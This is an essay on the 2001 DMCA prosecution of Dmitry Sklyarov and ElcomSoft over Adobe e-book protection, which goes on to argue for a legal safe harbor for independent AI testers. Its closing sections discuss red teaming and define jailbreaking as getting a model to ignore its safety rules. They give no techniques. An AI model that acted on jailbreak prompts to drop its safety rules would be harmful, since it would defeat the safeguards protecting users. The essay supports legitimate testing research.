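# The Sklyarov and ElcomSoft prosecution and the case for protecting independent AI testers

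## The arrest, the charges and the campaign to free Sklyarov

On July 16, 2001, the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a 27-year-old Russian programmer and doctoral student, at his hotel in Las Vegas. He had spoken the day before at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference, about the weak protection on e-books. Prosecutors charged him, and later his employer, the Moscow software company ElcomSoft, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that expanded copyright law to include rules against breaking digital locks. Sklyarov went home in December 2001, and a jury acquitted ElcomSoft a year later.

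The case comes up in debates about AI because people who test AI systems without the maker's permission may face liability under the same law. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) lists attacks on machine learning systems among the kinds of research most exposed to the DMCA. Such attacks are often part of red teaming, which means testing a system by trying, as an adversary would, to make it fail or misbehave. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to give independent testers a safe harbor, a promise to shield them from liability or penalties if they keep to stated conditions. They want to prevent a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful work for fear of legal trouble.

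### What Section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 of the copyright statute contains the DMCA's rules on digital locks and treats two kinds of lock differently. An access control, such as the password on a music streaming service, stops people from opening a work without permission. A use control, which the US Copyright Office calls a "copy control", lets people open the work but limits what they can do with it, such as copying or printing. One lock can do both, and the Office's *A Legal Overview of Section 1201* gives the protection on DVDs as an example.

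Section 1201 also distinguishes circumventing a lock from trafficking in tools that do so. Circumventing means avoiding, bypassing, removing or disabling the lock, and trafficking means making, importing, offering or providing the tools.

| | Circumventing the lock | Trafficking in tools |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Banned, 1201(a)(1) | Banned, 1201(a)(2) |
| Use control | Not banned | Banned, 1201(b) |

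Congress did not ban the act of removing a use control, because ordinary copyright law already dealt with illegal copying. If an e-book has only a use control, a buyer who removes it to print a chapter does not violate Section 1201, but whoever sold the buyer the tool does. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that took up Sklyarov's cause, objected to this difference. Its executive director, Shari Steele, wrote in the newsletter *FBI Arrests Programmer in Las Vegas for eBook Software* (2001) that Sklyarov had entered a twilight zone "where using a tool is legal, but building it is a crime."

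The trafficking ban covers a tool if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has little commercially significant use apart from circumvention, or if its seller knowingly markets it for circumvention. None of these tests depends on what customers later do with the tool.

The law's exemptions for research would have fitted Sklyarov's case badly. Under the statute, which the U.S. Copyright Office prints in *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, a good-faith encryption researcher may break an access control on a lawfully obtained work if the research requires it and the researcher first tried to get permission. The researcher may also build tools for the purpose and share them with collaborators. A separate exemption for security testing applies only when the owner or operator of the computer has authorized the test. Both exemptions lift only the bans in subsection (a),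 and prosecutors used subsection (b) against Sklyarov. A triennial exemption could not have helped either, because these temporary permissions, which the government grants after a Copyright Office review every three years, cover only the act of circumventing an access control. New exemptions for trafficking have to come from Congress.

Under Section 1204, a violation of Section 1201 is a crime only if the person acted willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, a condition missing from Steele's remark that building a tool is a crime. A first offense carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500,000, and the maximums double for later offenses. Nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions are exempt from the criminal provision. An injured company can sue even if the violation was not willful or for gain, and a court can award it between $200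 and $2,500 for each act, device or offer without proof of actual loss.

### The program and the FBI's affidavit

Adobe's eBook Reader was a free program for reading books bought online. When a customer bought a book, the retailer's computer, the customer's computer and usually an Adobe server exchanged messages that authorized the customer to read it only on that computer. The publisher could also choose whether to let the customer copy the text, print it or have the computer read it aloud.

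ElcomSoft's Advanced eBook Processor (AEBPR) turned such a book into an ordinary PDF file without these limits. ElcomSoft explained on its website that whatever checks Adobe's protection ran, it always ended by giving the Reader a decryption key, because the Reader could not open the book without one. Another program on the same computer could use that key to decrypt the file permanently. ElcomSoft charged $99 for the full program and offered a free demo that converted about the first 10% of a book.

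ElcomSoft said that AEBPR worked only on books the user had bought, and that it had priced the program far above a typical e-book ($10 to $30) to deter pirates. Kevin Nathanson, who managed Adobe's e-book products, told the FBI that the harm came from the "naked file" the program produced, which anyone could read on any computer without paying. The two accounts are compatible, since a user had to start with a purchased book but could then copy and share the unprotected file without restriction.

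Most of what is known about the days before the arrest comes from FBI agent Daniel O'Connell's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint, U.S. v. Sklyarov* (2001). O'Connell relied on interviews with Adobe employees and on ElcomSoft's website, where the company was posting regular and rather indignant updates on the dispute. ElcomSoft released AEBPR on June 20. On June 25, Adobe's anti-piracy team told ElcomSoft that the program was illegal and gave it five days to take the program down.

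Adobe acted before the five days were up. By June 26 it had asked ElcomSoft's internet provider, Verio, to shut down the site. That same day it bought a copy of AEBPR through RegNow, a payment company in Washington State, and met O'Connell in San Jose. Verio blocked the site on June 27, and ElcomSoft had it running elsewhere six hours later. Adobe complained to RegNow on June 28. The criminal complaint is dated July 7, 17 days after the program's release, and O'Connell swore to the affidavit on July 10. The arrest warrant is dated July 11, according to the list of court papers in Young (2001), *Public Records in USA v. Sklyarov*. Sklyarov gave his talk on July 15.

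O'Connell charged him with a single count under Section 1201(b), trafficking in a tool primarily designed to circumvent a use control, and with aiding and abetting. The closing paragraph of the affidavit, however, describes the lock as one that "effectively controls access to a work", which is the wording of subsection (a). Adobe's lock plausibly controlled both access and use, since it tied a book to one computer and limited copying and printing.

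The complaint named only Sklyarov. O'Connell's stated reason was that the program's opening screen, which an Adobe investigator had shown him, identified Sklyarov as the copyright holder. This was thin evidence of trafficking, because a copyright notice does not show who sold a product. Alexander Katalov, ElcomSoft's president, said that Sklyarov was only one of the programmers who had worked on the program. In its FAQ on the case, EFF said that, as it understood the facts, Sklyarov had no part in distribution, and that a later version of the program appeared to name ElcomSoft as the copyright holder.

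O'Connell used the conference mainly to identify Sklyarov and place him in Las Vegas. The Adobe investigator had told him about the talk, and he looked it up on the DEF CON website. He copied the site's description of the event as a "computer underground party for hackers", its summary of the talk, which promised to demonstrate how weak several e-book formats were, and Sklyarov's statement that he worked for ElcomSoft. The U.S. Attorney's Office's announcement of the arrest, *Russian Man Charged in California under Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, also gave the talk its own paragraph, so it is not surprising that many people thought the talk was the offense.

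EFF later said that Sklyarov was arrested "for allegedly trafficking in software", not for his speech at the conference. It added that if he had stayed away, he "would have remained outside US jurisdiction", which would probably have made an arrest less likely. EFF had taken a very different position in the first week, when Steele wrote to Attorney General John Ashcroft on July 20 that Sklyarov was being "held captive for the content of his ideas". The later answer fits the documents better, since the warrant came four days before the talk and no charge mentions the talk. But an invitation to present research brought him within reach of the FBI.

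### EFF's campaign and Adobe's reversal

A court in Las Vegas ordered Sklyarov held without bail and sent to California. EFF focused first on Adobe, whose complaint had started the case. *Protest Adobe's Role in Jailing Programmer Sklyarov* (2001) called people to a march on the company's San Jose headquarters on Monday, July 23, which EFF was organizing with BoycottAdobe.com and the members of an email list. EFF also arranged to meet Adobe's executives that morning, and declined to endorse the boycott while it might still change their minds. Some activists on the list distrusted this approach, but the distrust mostly faded once Adobe gave way, according to *Free Sklyarov update*, a report from that week.

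About 100 people marched in San Jose. McCullagh (2001), in *Feds have not dropped charges; "Free Dmitry" website defacements*, reported protests in at least 10 cities that day, while Publishers Weekly put the number at 23 cities around the world. Inside the building, EFF board members and Adobe talked for more than two hours and reached a deal. (EFF later dated these talks to July 20, but its own newsletter of July 22 lists the meeting as still to come, and McCullagh described it as taking place during the Monday march.)

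In the joint statement that followed, *Adobe, Electronic Frontier Foundation Call for Release of Russian Programmer* (2001), Adobe recommended Sklyarov's release and withdrew its support for the criminal complaint. Colleen Pouliot, its general counsel, said that Adobe still strongly supported the DMCA but that prosecuting this individual served nobody's interests. She added that AEBPR was no longer on sale in the United States, so "from that perspective the DMCA worked." Adobe already had what its June letters had asked for, so it lost little by withdrawing its support.

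Publishers disagreed about the prosecution. Pat Schroeder, president of the Association of American Publishers, backed the Justice Department and compared AEBPR to handing out the keys to a bookstore. The Electronic Publishers Coalition, a trade group of e-book companies, condemned the use of criminal charges in what it considered a commercial dispute.

Adobe's change of mind did not bind the government. Matt Jacobs, an assistant US attorney, told McCullagh that "Adobe is not a party to that action." EFF therefore tried the same combination of talks and pressure on the prosecutors. Steele (2001), in *EFF Letter to US Atty. Mueller Seeking Release of Dmitry Sklyarov*, asked for a meeting with Robert Mueller, then the US Attorney in San Francisco and President Bush's nominee to run the FBI. She offered to hold off on new protests if he agreed to meet by the end of the next day. The prosecutors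 met with EFF on July 27. They listened and asked questions about the DMCA but did not agree to drop the case. EFF (2001) announced the outcome that day and called on its supporters to resume protesting, with protests due the following Monday in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Boston, Chicago and Minneapolis.

It is hard to tell how much the campaign achieved beyond changing Adobe's position. EFF said in December that its talks with the company had weakened the case against Sklyarov. That may be true, but a month after those talks, prosecutors had increased the charges from one count to five.

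### The indictment and the December agreement

Sklyarov spent three weeks in custody, first in Las Vegas, then at a federal transfer center in Oklahoma City, and from August 3 in San Jose. He left jail on August 6 on $50,000 bail, under an agreement with the government, on condition that he stay in Northern California. On August 28 a grand jury indicted him and ElcomSoft together. The charges in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Indictment* (2001) were these:

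| Count | Charge | Conduct alleged | Maximum for Sklyarov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy to traffic | Creating, marketing and selling AEBPR | 5 years, $250,000 |
| 2 | Trafficking in a tool primarily designed for circumvention | Offering AEBPR for sale, June 20 to July 15 | 5 years, $500,000 |
| 3 | Trafficking in a tool primarily designed for circumvention | Selling one copy on June 26 | 5 years, $500,000 |
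| 4 | Trafficking in a tool marketed for circumvention | Marketing AEBPR, June 20 to July 15 | 5 years, $500,000 |
| 5 | Trafficking in a tool marketed for circumvention | Selling one copy on June 26 | 5 years, $500,000 |

Sklyarov's maximum penalties added up to 25 years in prison and $2.25 million in fines. ElcomSoft faced up to $2.5 million in fines because the maximum conspiracy fine for a corporation was $500,000. *Copyright violation charges to be dropped against Russian computer programmer* (Bergstein, 2001) gave Sklyarov's maximum as five years and $500,000, which is the figure for a single trafficking count. Even the larger total was a poor guide to the sentence he risked, because the five counts overlapped, covering the same few weeks of business, and the U.S. Attorney's Office noted that federal sentencing guidelines and the judge's discretion would determine any punishment.

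Counts 3 and 5 rest on one sale, to a buyer in San Jose who paid about $99 on June 26. The date, price and city match Adobe's test purchase. ElcomSoft reportedly sold fewer than 10 copies, including Adobe's, so there were few other possible buyers.

The sources disagree about when sales stopped. ElcomSoft wrote on its website that it had asked RegNow to stop selling AEBPR after Adobe's complaint of June 28. O'Connell still found the program listed at RegNow on July 2, but when he selected it for purchase the link took him to ElcomSoft's home page, so the listing does not prove that anyone could still buy it. EFF concluded from the same affidavit that sales had ended by July 3. The grand jury alleged that the offer continued until about July 15. (EFF's questions and answers give the date in the indictment as July 20, which is a mistake.)

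The best evidence for the earlier date is Sklyarov's statement in his December agreement, which prosecutors published. He said that he had revised AEBPR some time after June 29 to defeat a new version of Adobe's Reader, and that ElcomSoft had already stopped selling the program by then. The revised AEBPR on the website decrypted only part of a book unless the user already had the full earlier version installed, and it gave no way to buy the full program. ElcomSoft apparently kept giving away a limited version after it stopped selling the full one, though none of this affects the June 26 sale.

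Judge Ronald Whyte approved the agreement on December 13. The government deferred the charges against Sklyarov for a year or until ElcomSoft's case ended, whichever took longer, and promised to dismiss them if he kept to the terms. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, he had to give a deposition, appear at ElcomSoft's trial and testify truthfully. He could return to Russia in the meantime, but had to report regularly to the court's pretrial services by telephone and break no laws. Hoppin (2001), in *Feds Drop Case Against Russian*, and other reporters described the deferred charges as dropped.

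He also had to admit his conduct in court, and his admissions are more useful than most of what either side said about him that summer. He said he had written part of AEBPR for both his dissertation and his job, as a practical application of his research and to demonstrate weaknesses in the protection of PDF files. He had believed that ElcomSoft would charge for the full version. He also said that the program's only use was to create an unprotected copy of a document, and that he had developed the later revision "as a matter of competition." By his own account, the code was both doctoral research and a commercial product, and he gave that account under an agreement that rewarded him for telling the truth. He did not concede in the statement that he had meant to break the law.

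Sklyarov's lawyer, John Keker, said that the deal gave him everything an acquittal could have given him, and more. Steele was glad to see him go home but disappointed that the government would not admit a mistake. The prosecutors had secured Sklyarov as a witness, but the defense said in its statement that ElcomSoft expected to call him too, and that his account would be the same whichever side questioned him. The company had earlier offered to take his place as the sole defendant. Katalov said that now that it was alone in the case, it no longer had to worry about Sklyarov going to jail and could defend itself more aggressively.

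## What the judge and the jury decided

ElcomSoft asked Judge Whyte to dismiss the indictment, arguing first that it had acted in Russia and then that the law was unconstitutional. He refused both times, and the case went to a jury in December 2002.

### The rulings before the trial

In a filing that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2002) put online, ElcomSoft wrote that it had designed the program and its web pages in Russia and released the program from there. It added that Section 1201(b) bans providing a tool but not downloading or owning one. On this view, ElcomSoft's American customers had done nothing illegal, and all of its own conduct had taken place abroad.

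Whyte ruled against the company on March 27, 2002. In his *Order Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2002), he wrote that he did not need to decide whether the DMCA applies outside the United States, because enough of the conduct had happened there. ElcomSoft had offered AEBPR from a US server, buyers in the United States, including one in California, had obtained copies, and a US company had received the payments. The order, a few paragraphs long, leaves open how a court would treat a foreign developer that used a foreign server and a foreign payment company.

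The constitutional ruling followed on May 8. Much of it concerns fair use, the rule that lets people copy from a work without permission for purposes such as criticism, teaching or research. Courts decide case by case whether a use is fair.

ElcomSoft argued that Section 1201(b) was too vague to be a criminal law. Congress had left it legal to remove a use control, partly to protect fair use, so ElcomSoft reasoned that it could only have meant to ban tools intended for copyright infringement. But the same program can be used for both fair use and infringement, and ElcomSoft argued that the statute gave developers no way to know which tools were illegal.

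Whyte (2002), in *United States v. Elcom Ltd*, rejected the premise that a tool's legality depends on what the customer wants to do with it. He found nothing in the statutory definitions to support it. He concluded that Congress had banned all circumvention tools, including those meant for fair use, because it expected people to use most of them for infringement. He called this "part of the sacrifice Congress was willing to make" to fight piracy. If the law bans every such tool, developers do not have to guess which ones are illegal.

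The word "all" needs qualifying, because a tool is illegal only if it meets one of the statute's tests of design, commercial use or marketing. A general-purpose program does not become illegal just because somebody uses it to break a digital lock.

Prosecutors argued that the First Amendment did not apply because neither selling technology nor object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, is speech. Whyte disagreed on both points. He reasoned that a ban on selling newspapers would raise a First Amendment question even if owning them stayed legal, and that object code is just a translation of ideas into another language.

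ElcomSoft still lost the argument, because the protection speech receives depends on why the government restricts it. If Congress had banned AEBPR for the ideas in its code, the ban would have had to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Whyte found that Congress was concerned only with what the code does. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law survives if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

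Judge Whyte accepted that preventing piracy and promoting electronic commerce were important interests. ElcomSoft argued that Congress could have raised the penalties for infringers instead. Whyte replied that prosecuting every pirate around the world might be impossible, but they all need tools, so it was reasonable to target the people who sell those tools. He conceded that fair use had become harder, but said it had not disappeared, since a reader could still retype a passage. He compared a protected e-book to an edition of Shakespeare printed on paper that is hard to photocopy.

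This answer works well for someone who wants to quote a paragraph, but less well for a visually impaired reader when the publisher has switched off the read-aloud function, or for someone who wants a backup. Whyte thought a court would probably treat a personal backup of an e-book as fair use, but he found no generally recognized right to make one.

### Later First Amendment rulings

Whyte relied heavily on *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which a federal appeals court in New York upheld a ban on distributing a program that decrypted DVDs. In a 2022 opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, noted that *Corley* was still the only appeals court decision to have directly addressed whether the DMCA was constitutional.

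The 2022 opinion came in a lawsuit by Matthew Green, a computer science professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Huang, an inventor. Green looks for security flaws in widely used systems and said fear of liability had kept him from investigating certain devices. Huang wanted to sell a device that would let people save and edit protected video streams. They challenged Section 1201(a), which covers access controls, rather than the subsection used against ElcomSoft.

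The court reasoned much as Whyte had. It held that the law targets circumvention and the supply of tools for it, not the expressive content of code, and that the law easily survives intermediate scrutiny as applied to Huang's device. Green lost because his planned book on how to circumvent access controls would not violate the trafficking ban, a more comforting reason for researchers. He had also obtained a triennial exemption in 2018 that covered his security research.

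Green and Huang then dropped the claims about their own activities and argued that Section 1201(a) was invalid for everyone. Pillard (2024), in *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, rejected this argument for a unanimous court. She compared circumvention to trespassing and circumvention tools to lock picks, and found that the plaintiffs had not plausibly identified even one unconstitutional application. But she did not rule out that some exist. A researcher facing liability for a particular act of circumvention can still argue that the law is unconstitutional as applied to it.

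Courts also disagree about how much Section 1201(a) covers. As Pillard noted, the Federal Circuit held in 2004 that it covers only circumvention reasonably related to rights that copyright protects. The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, disagreed in 2010, and no other appeals court has adopted the narrower reading. Pillard did not choose between the two readings because nobody had asked her to.

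### The trial

Bowman (2002) reported in *ElcomSoft verdict* that both sides agreed ElcomSoft had sold software designed to break copy protection, so the trial depended on what the company had been thinking. Scott Frewing, the prosecutor, told the jury that ElcomSoft was "selling a burglar tool for software to make a profit". In his closing argument, he brought up Enron and WorldCom and said that ElcomSoft had to follow the rules just like American corporations.

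Frewing played an hour of Sklyarov's videotaped deposition instead of calling him to the stand (Mark, 2002, *Sklyarov Admits to Targeting PDF Weaknesses*). As in his December agreement, Sklyarov described the program as both a commercial product and part of his dissertation, and he now put his share of the work at about 80%. He had known that people could use it for "bad purposes" and had urged ElcomSoft to post a disclaimer.

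The defense put Sklyarov on the stand on December 9. He testified that he had wanted to let the legal owners of e-books remove restrictions, which he believed fair use allowed. Reporters disagreed on the most important point, whether he thought the program was legal. Mark (2002) wrote in *Sklyarov Takes Stand as ElcomSoft Begins Defense* that Sklyarov knew the program might violate US copyright law, though it was legal in Russia. Bowman wrote that he did not think it was illicit. He may have said both, since a person can see a legal risk and still believe he is in the right.

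The defense centered on fair use, even though the May ruling had made it irrelevant to whether AEBPR was a banned tool. Frewing told the jurors that the law applied even if customers had used the program for fair use. The argument could still help ElcomSoft by showing that its managers had honestly believed their product was legal. Vladimir Katalov, the managing director, testified to that effect. His brother Alexander, the president, said he had known about the DMCA before sales began and had been pleased with it: "I thought this law protects my software from stealing" (Glasner, 2002, *Defense Rests in ElcomSoft Trial*).

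Joseph Burton, ElcomSoft's lawyer, also pointed to another ElcomSoft program, which removed the protection from ordinary PDF files. It used the same decryption code as AEBPR, ElcomSoft had sold it for almost a year before AEBPR, and Adobe had not complained about it. This was some of his best evidence, because it gave the company a concrete reason to think AEBPR was legal too.

On cross-examination, an Adobe engineer admitted that two firms the company had hired to search the web for unauthorized e-books had found none. The admission made the "burglar tool" comparison look overblown, but it proves little about what AEBPR could have done if it had stayed on sale. ElcomSoft had offered it for only about 10 days and sold about 20 copies, nine of them in the United States (Porterfield, 2002, *Russian software firm found innocent in copyright violation trial*). Other reports give a total of 25,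 or only five American sales. The American buyers included Los Alamos National Laboratory and the bank Credit Suisse First Boston, which were unlikely to post pirated e-books online.

The two sides also argued about how ElcomSoft had reacted to Adobe's complaint. Prosecution witnesses said that it had only posted a notice telling customers not to use the program illegally. But according to InternetNews' *ElcomSoft Jury to Hear Final Arguments*, Ryan Dewell, who worked for the American reseller, testified that Alexander Katalov had asked for sales to stop within Adobe's five-day deadline. A second version with its own product code had stayed on the list for a few more days, which Dewell called "an oversight on our part". This may explain the listing the FBI found on July 2. Frewing replied that ElcomSoft had given in only after Adobe contacted the reseller, because it did not want to lose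 an important source of revenue.

### The dispute over "willfully"

The DMCA makes trafficking a crime only if it is willful, so the definition of "willful" could decide the case. The lawyers had been arguing over it since at least October. In *Trial Brief Re*, Burton, Sutro and Iskander (2002) quoted and attacked the government's proposed instruction. They set out their own in *Defendant's Proposed Jury Instructions* (2002). The table compares the two proposals with what Whyte told the jury, as Bowman reported it.

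| | What "willfully" means | Could ignorance of the law be a defense? |
|---|---|---|
| Government's proposal | Acting voluntarily and intentionally, and not through ignorance, mistake or accident | No, as the defense read it |
| Defense's proposal | Knowing that selling or marketing such a program was illegal, and then deciding to break the law | Yes |
| Whyte's instruction | Knowing that the conduct was illegal and intending to violate the law | Yes |

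The government said it had taken its wording from the Ninth Circuit's manual of jury instructions. The defense pointed out that the manual has "knowingly" where the government had written "voluntarily". The defense argued that with this change, prosecutors would only have to show that ElcomSoft had meant to sell its program, which nobody denied. The government's wording does mention ignorance, but it is unclear whether that includes ignorance of the law.

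Ignorance of the law is usually no excuse. Orin Kerr, a law professor at George Washington University, explained the exception in a note that appears in *Verdict's in* (2002). When Congress limits a crime to willful violations, prosecutors generally have to prove that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal. Courts have applied this rule to tax crimes because tax law is so complicated that people can break it without realizing, and Kerr thought the same reasoning applied to the DMCA. The defense made the comparison with tax law too, and relied on a 1991 Supreme Court tax case, *Cheek v. United States*, to argue that ElcomSoft's belief only had to be sincere and did not have to be reasonable. (The defense lawyers had apparently worked from a tax template, because one of their proposed instructions told the jury that ElcomSoft stood accused of "criminal tax evasion".)

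Whyte's instruction was close to what the defense had asked for. He added that offering a product that could violate copyrights was not enough for a conviction.

This shaped the closing arguments on December 12, which Glasner (2002) reported in *ElcomSoft Case in Jurors' Hands*. Frewing said ElcomSoft was unquestionably aware of the law, since both Katalovs had admitted it in court. Burton asked why a company would openly sell a program, and even write press releases about it, if it knew the program was illegal. "Talk about stupid," he said. Frewing's evidence showed that the Katalovs knew the DMCA existed, but the instruction required him to prove they knew it covered AEBPR.

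### The verdict and its legal weight

The jury acquitted ElcomSoft on all five counts on December 17. During deliberations, the jurors asked Whyte to clarify fair use and to give them the full text of the DMCA, which is over 100 pages long. He declined to give them the text but offered to answer questions about the relevant parts, according to a Wired report quoted in a mailing-list discussion titled *keep them ignorant*.

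The foreman, Dennis Strader, gave reporters two explanations for the acquittal. Out-Law News' *Jury acquits Russian developers in landmark copyright case* reports that the jurors thought AEBPR did break the DMCA but that ElcomSoft had not knowingly broken the law. The jurors found the statute confusing themselves, which helped persuade them that Russian executives might not fully understand it. But Strader also told the Associated Press that the fair-use argument had made a big impact. With these e-books, he said, "you have no rights at all, and the jury had trouble with that concept."

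Some observers concluded that the jurors had gone beyond the question of willfulness, and one suggested possible jury nullification, in which jurors acquit because they reject the law itself. That is possible, but nullification isn't needed to reconcile Strader's two explanations. Jurors who found it hard to believe that the law left e-book buyers with so few rights could easily have thought that the Katalovs had found it hard to believe too. Juries do not have to give reasons, and only the foreman's account is available.

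The verdict binds no later court. Prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal, and ElcomSoft had nothing to appeal because it won, so no higher court reviewed Whyte's rulings. His reading of Section 1201(b) as a ban on all circumvention tools therefore stood, although a trial judge's opinion can only persuade other courts. *Verdict Delivers Blow to the DMCA* (Berger, 2002) reports that Kevin Ryan, the US Attorney, said he was pleased that the judge had upheld both the DMCA and the power of American courts to hear such cases. Before the trial, Burton told an audience at DEF CON that people needed a standard for what they could legally do under the DMCA and that this case was a chance to set one, according to IT World Canada. The acquittal did not set one, because the jury never had to find that anything ElcomSoft did was legal.

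The defense that worked for ElcomSoft is also weaker for anyone who knows the law better than the Katalovs did. A developer who has read Whyte's opinion can hardly claim to believe that a fair-use purpose makes a circumvention tool legal, and a lawyer or an experienced security researcher would have more trouble persuading a jury of an honest mistake. A complaint from the affected company is probably not enough on its own to prove willfulness. The day before the June 26 sale, Adobe told ElcomSoft that AEBPR was illegal, and the jury still acquitted. The defense does not help in a civil suit, where willfulness does not matter.

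Fred von Lohmann, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), said in its *Jury Acquits Elcomsoft in eBook Copyright Case* (2002) that the verdict sent "a strong message to federal prosecutors" who wanted to jail people for making tools that copyright owners dislike. He conceded elsewhere that it created no direct legal precedent. *ElcomSoft gets off* (2002), an article on the Linux news site LWN, argued that the DMCA's chilling effect would be "undiminished", because companies had seen that the law could lead to arrests and expensive trials even for defendants who win. A reader objected that Whyte's definition of "willful" required prosecutors to prove much more than the government had wanted. That is true, but a better chance of acquittal does little for people who cannot afford a trial.

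Lawyers who followed the case expected prosecutors to be more careful. Evan Cox, whose clients included supporters of the DMCA, said it was hard to imagine winning on willfulness "without a signed confession by the defendant." Jonathan Band, a longtime critic of the law, advised prosecutors to choose cases that involved actual piracy, according to *Verdict Seen As Blow to DMCA* (Glasner, 2002). Cox was too pessimistic, since prosecutors later won convictions in two criminal trafficking cases that Pillard cites. In 2008 an appeals court upheld the sentence of a defendant who had sold counterfeit cards for watching satellite television without a subscription, and in 2014 another upheld a conviction for selling chips that let game consoles run pirated games. Both cases fit Band's advice much better than ElcomSoft's did, but two cases are too few to show that the verdict changed what prosecutors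 did.

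## The argument that the case shows why AI testers need a safe harbor

Sklyarov and ElcomSoft both avoided conviction, but only after he had spent three weeks in custody and the case had lasted 17 months. Anyone deciding whether to publish a flaw in somebody else's product has to consider the time and money they could lose even if they are acquitted. Criminals who would exploit the same flaw are already willing to break the law, so legal risk mostly discourages the people who would have reported it. If that is right, researchers, including AI testers, need protection they can rely on before they start work.

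The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who had been in the audience at DEF CON, made the core of this argument three weeks after the arrest. In *Arrest of Computer Researcher Is Arrest of First Amendment Rights*, Schneier (2001) predicted that the charges would fail but that "their chilling effect on other researchers" would last. He compared the entertainment industry to the National Security Agency, which had used export controls for years to keep encryption from spreading. Many people doubted that the controls were constitutional, but by his account nobody tested them in court, and the agency gained from every day of delay.

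Schneier correctly predicted that the charges would fail. He also considered the DMCA unconstitutional, but Judge Whyte upheld it, and the acquittal left it in force.

### What researchers did in 2001

Alan Cox, a British programmer and leading Linux developer, resigned from the committee planning a Linux conference for USENIX, an American computing association. In his resignation letter, which EFF printed on July 22, he wrote that it was no longer safe for foreign software engineers to visit the United States, and he urged organizers to hold their conferences elsewhere. EFF said similar resignations were increasing but named no one else.

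Four days later, Ross Anderson, the head of Cambridge University's computer security group, wrote to Robert Mueller, the US Attorney. In *The Sklyarov case* (2001), he said he was alarmed that the United States might arrest him for research he had done in Cambridge and published through the usual academic channels. Because of the DMCA, his colleagues had decided to hold their next Information Hiding Workshop in Eindhoven instead of at MIT, and he thought a second conference, on encryption, was unlikely to return to the United States soon.

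Anderson did his smartcard research in partnership with two companies, and it threatened the business of Atmel, an American competitor. He also asked Mueller whether Atmel could have him arrested if he published an attack that broke its product but not his partners' products. Many academics have similar commercial ties, so even the prosecution of a software company can worry them.

In August the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had broken the encryption in Intel's system for protecting digital video. He visited the United States regularly, and he declined to discuss the details even with Intel.

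Besides the arrest, these researchers had in mind the case of Edward Felten, a Princeton professor who, with his team, had written a paper on weaknesses in new technology for protecting digital music. According to EFF, the Recording Industry Association of America, the technology company Verance and the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) threatened to use the DMCA against the team over their presentation of the paper. EFF then sued on behalf of the team and USENIX. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a paper from the same period, cites Felten's declaration to the court as evidence that Section 1201 could chill the whole field, and suggests that Congress hold hearings on it.

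The effects of the two episodes are hard to separate. EFF connected Cox's resignation to both. Anderson blamed the DMCA in general for the workshop's move, which his colleagues had decided on no later than ten days after the arrest, and possibly before it. The reactions also differed in how much they harmed other people. The workshop moved to Eindhoven but was not lost, and Cox gave up a committee seat but no project. Ferguson, however, withheld a finding from the company that could have fixed the problem, and the argument for a safe harbor concerns that kind of loss.

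### What later interviews found

Park and Thomas (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*. They spoke to 36 researchers in the United States and Britain with experience of legal risk, who discussed 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. Park and Thomas also spoke to eight lawyers and other professionals who had together supported thousands of researchers.

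*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reported that some participants had abandoned projects, avoided certain areas of research or kept their findings to themselves. Some had stockpiles of flaws they were afraid to disclose. A stranger offered one of them a large sum for the stockpile and the researcher's silence. The researcher reported considering the offer before turning it down. Another participant had spent many months in jail.

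Participants said legal threats were disruptive and costly even when the legal basis was doubtful and nobody followed through. One lawyer said turning up on a client's behalf was often enough to make a company back off. This suggests some threats work mainly on people without a lawyer.

The researchers' most common worry was contract law, because testing a system often breaches its terms of service. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, came second, and the DMCA third. Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams of the Center for Democracy & Technology had already heard both statutes raised in interviews with 20 security researchers, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*.

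Interviews like these are good evidence that legal risk changes what some researchers do, and they show how it happens. They cannot show how common the problem is, because Park and Thomas chose people who had already encountered legal risk. Even some of these people carried on regardless. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reports a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists. Half had received at least one legal threat, but most respondents did not retract or change their work. The survey may understate the effect, because a survey of threats can easily miss people who gave up before anyone had a reason to threaten them.

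It is even harder to say how much of the fear comes from Sklyarov's arrest, which is at most one influence among many. A researcher who drops a project in 2026 may be thinking of a colleague's experience, a university lawyer's advice or the terms of service.

### The proposal for AI

Longpre and colleagues applied the argument to AI in March 2024, and later proposals draw on their paper. Other researchers had already proposed a safe harbor for studying social media in 2022. In 2023, the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research, asked governments to extend such protection to AI red teaming.

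The terms of service at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other leading companies prohibited many of the tests these researchers wanted to do, such as jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The terms let a company close a tester's account without explanation or take legal action. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who was investigating whether the system plagiarized existing images. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees.

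The main AI examples cited in the argument for a safe harbor involve testers who lost their accounts, not testers who were sued. The closest example to a legal attack came after the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. OpenAI responded by arguing that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

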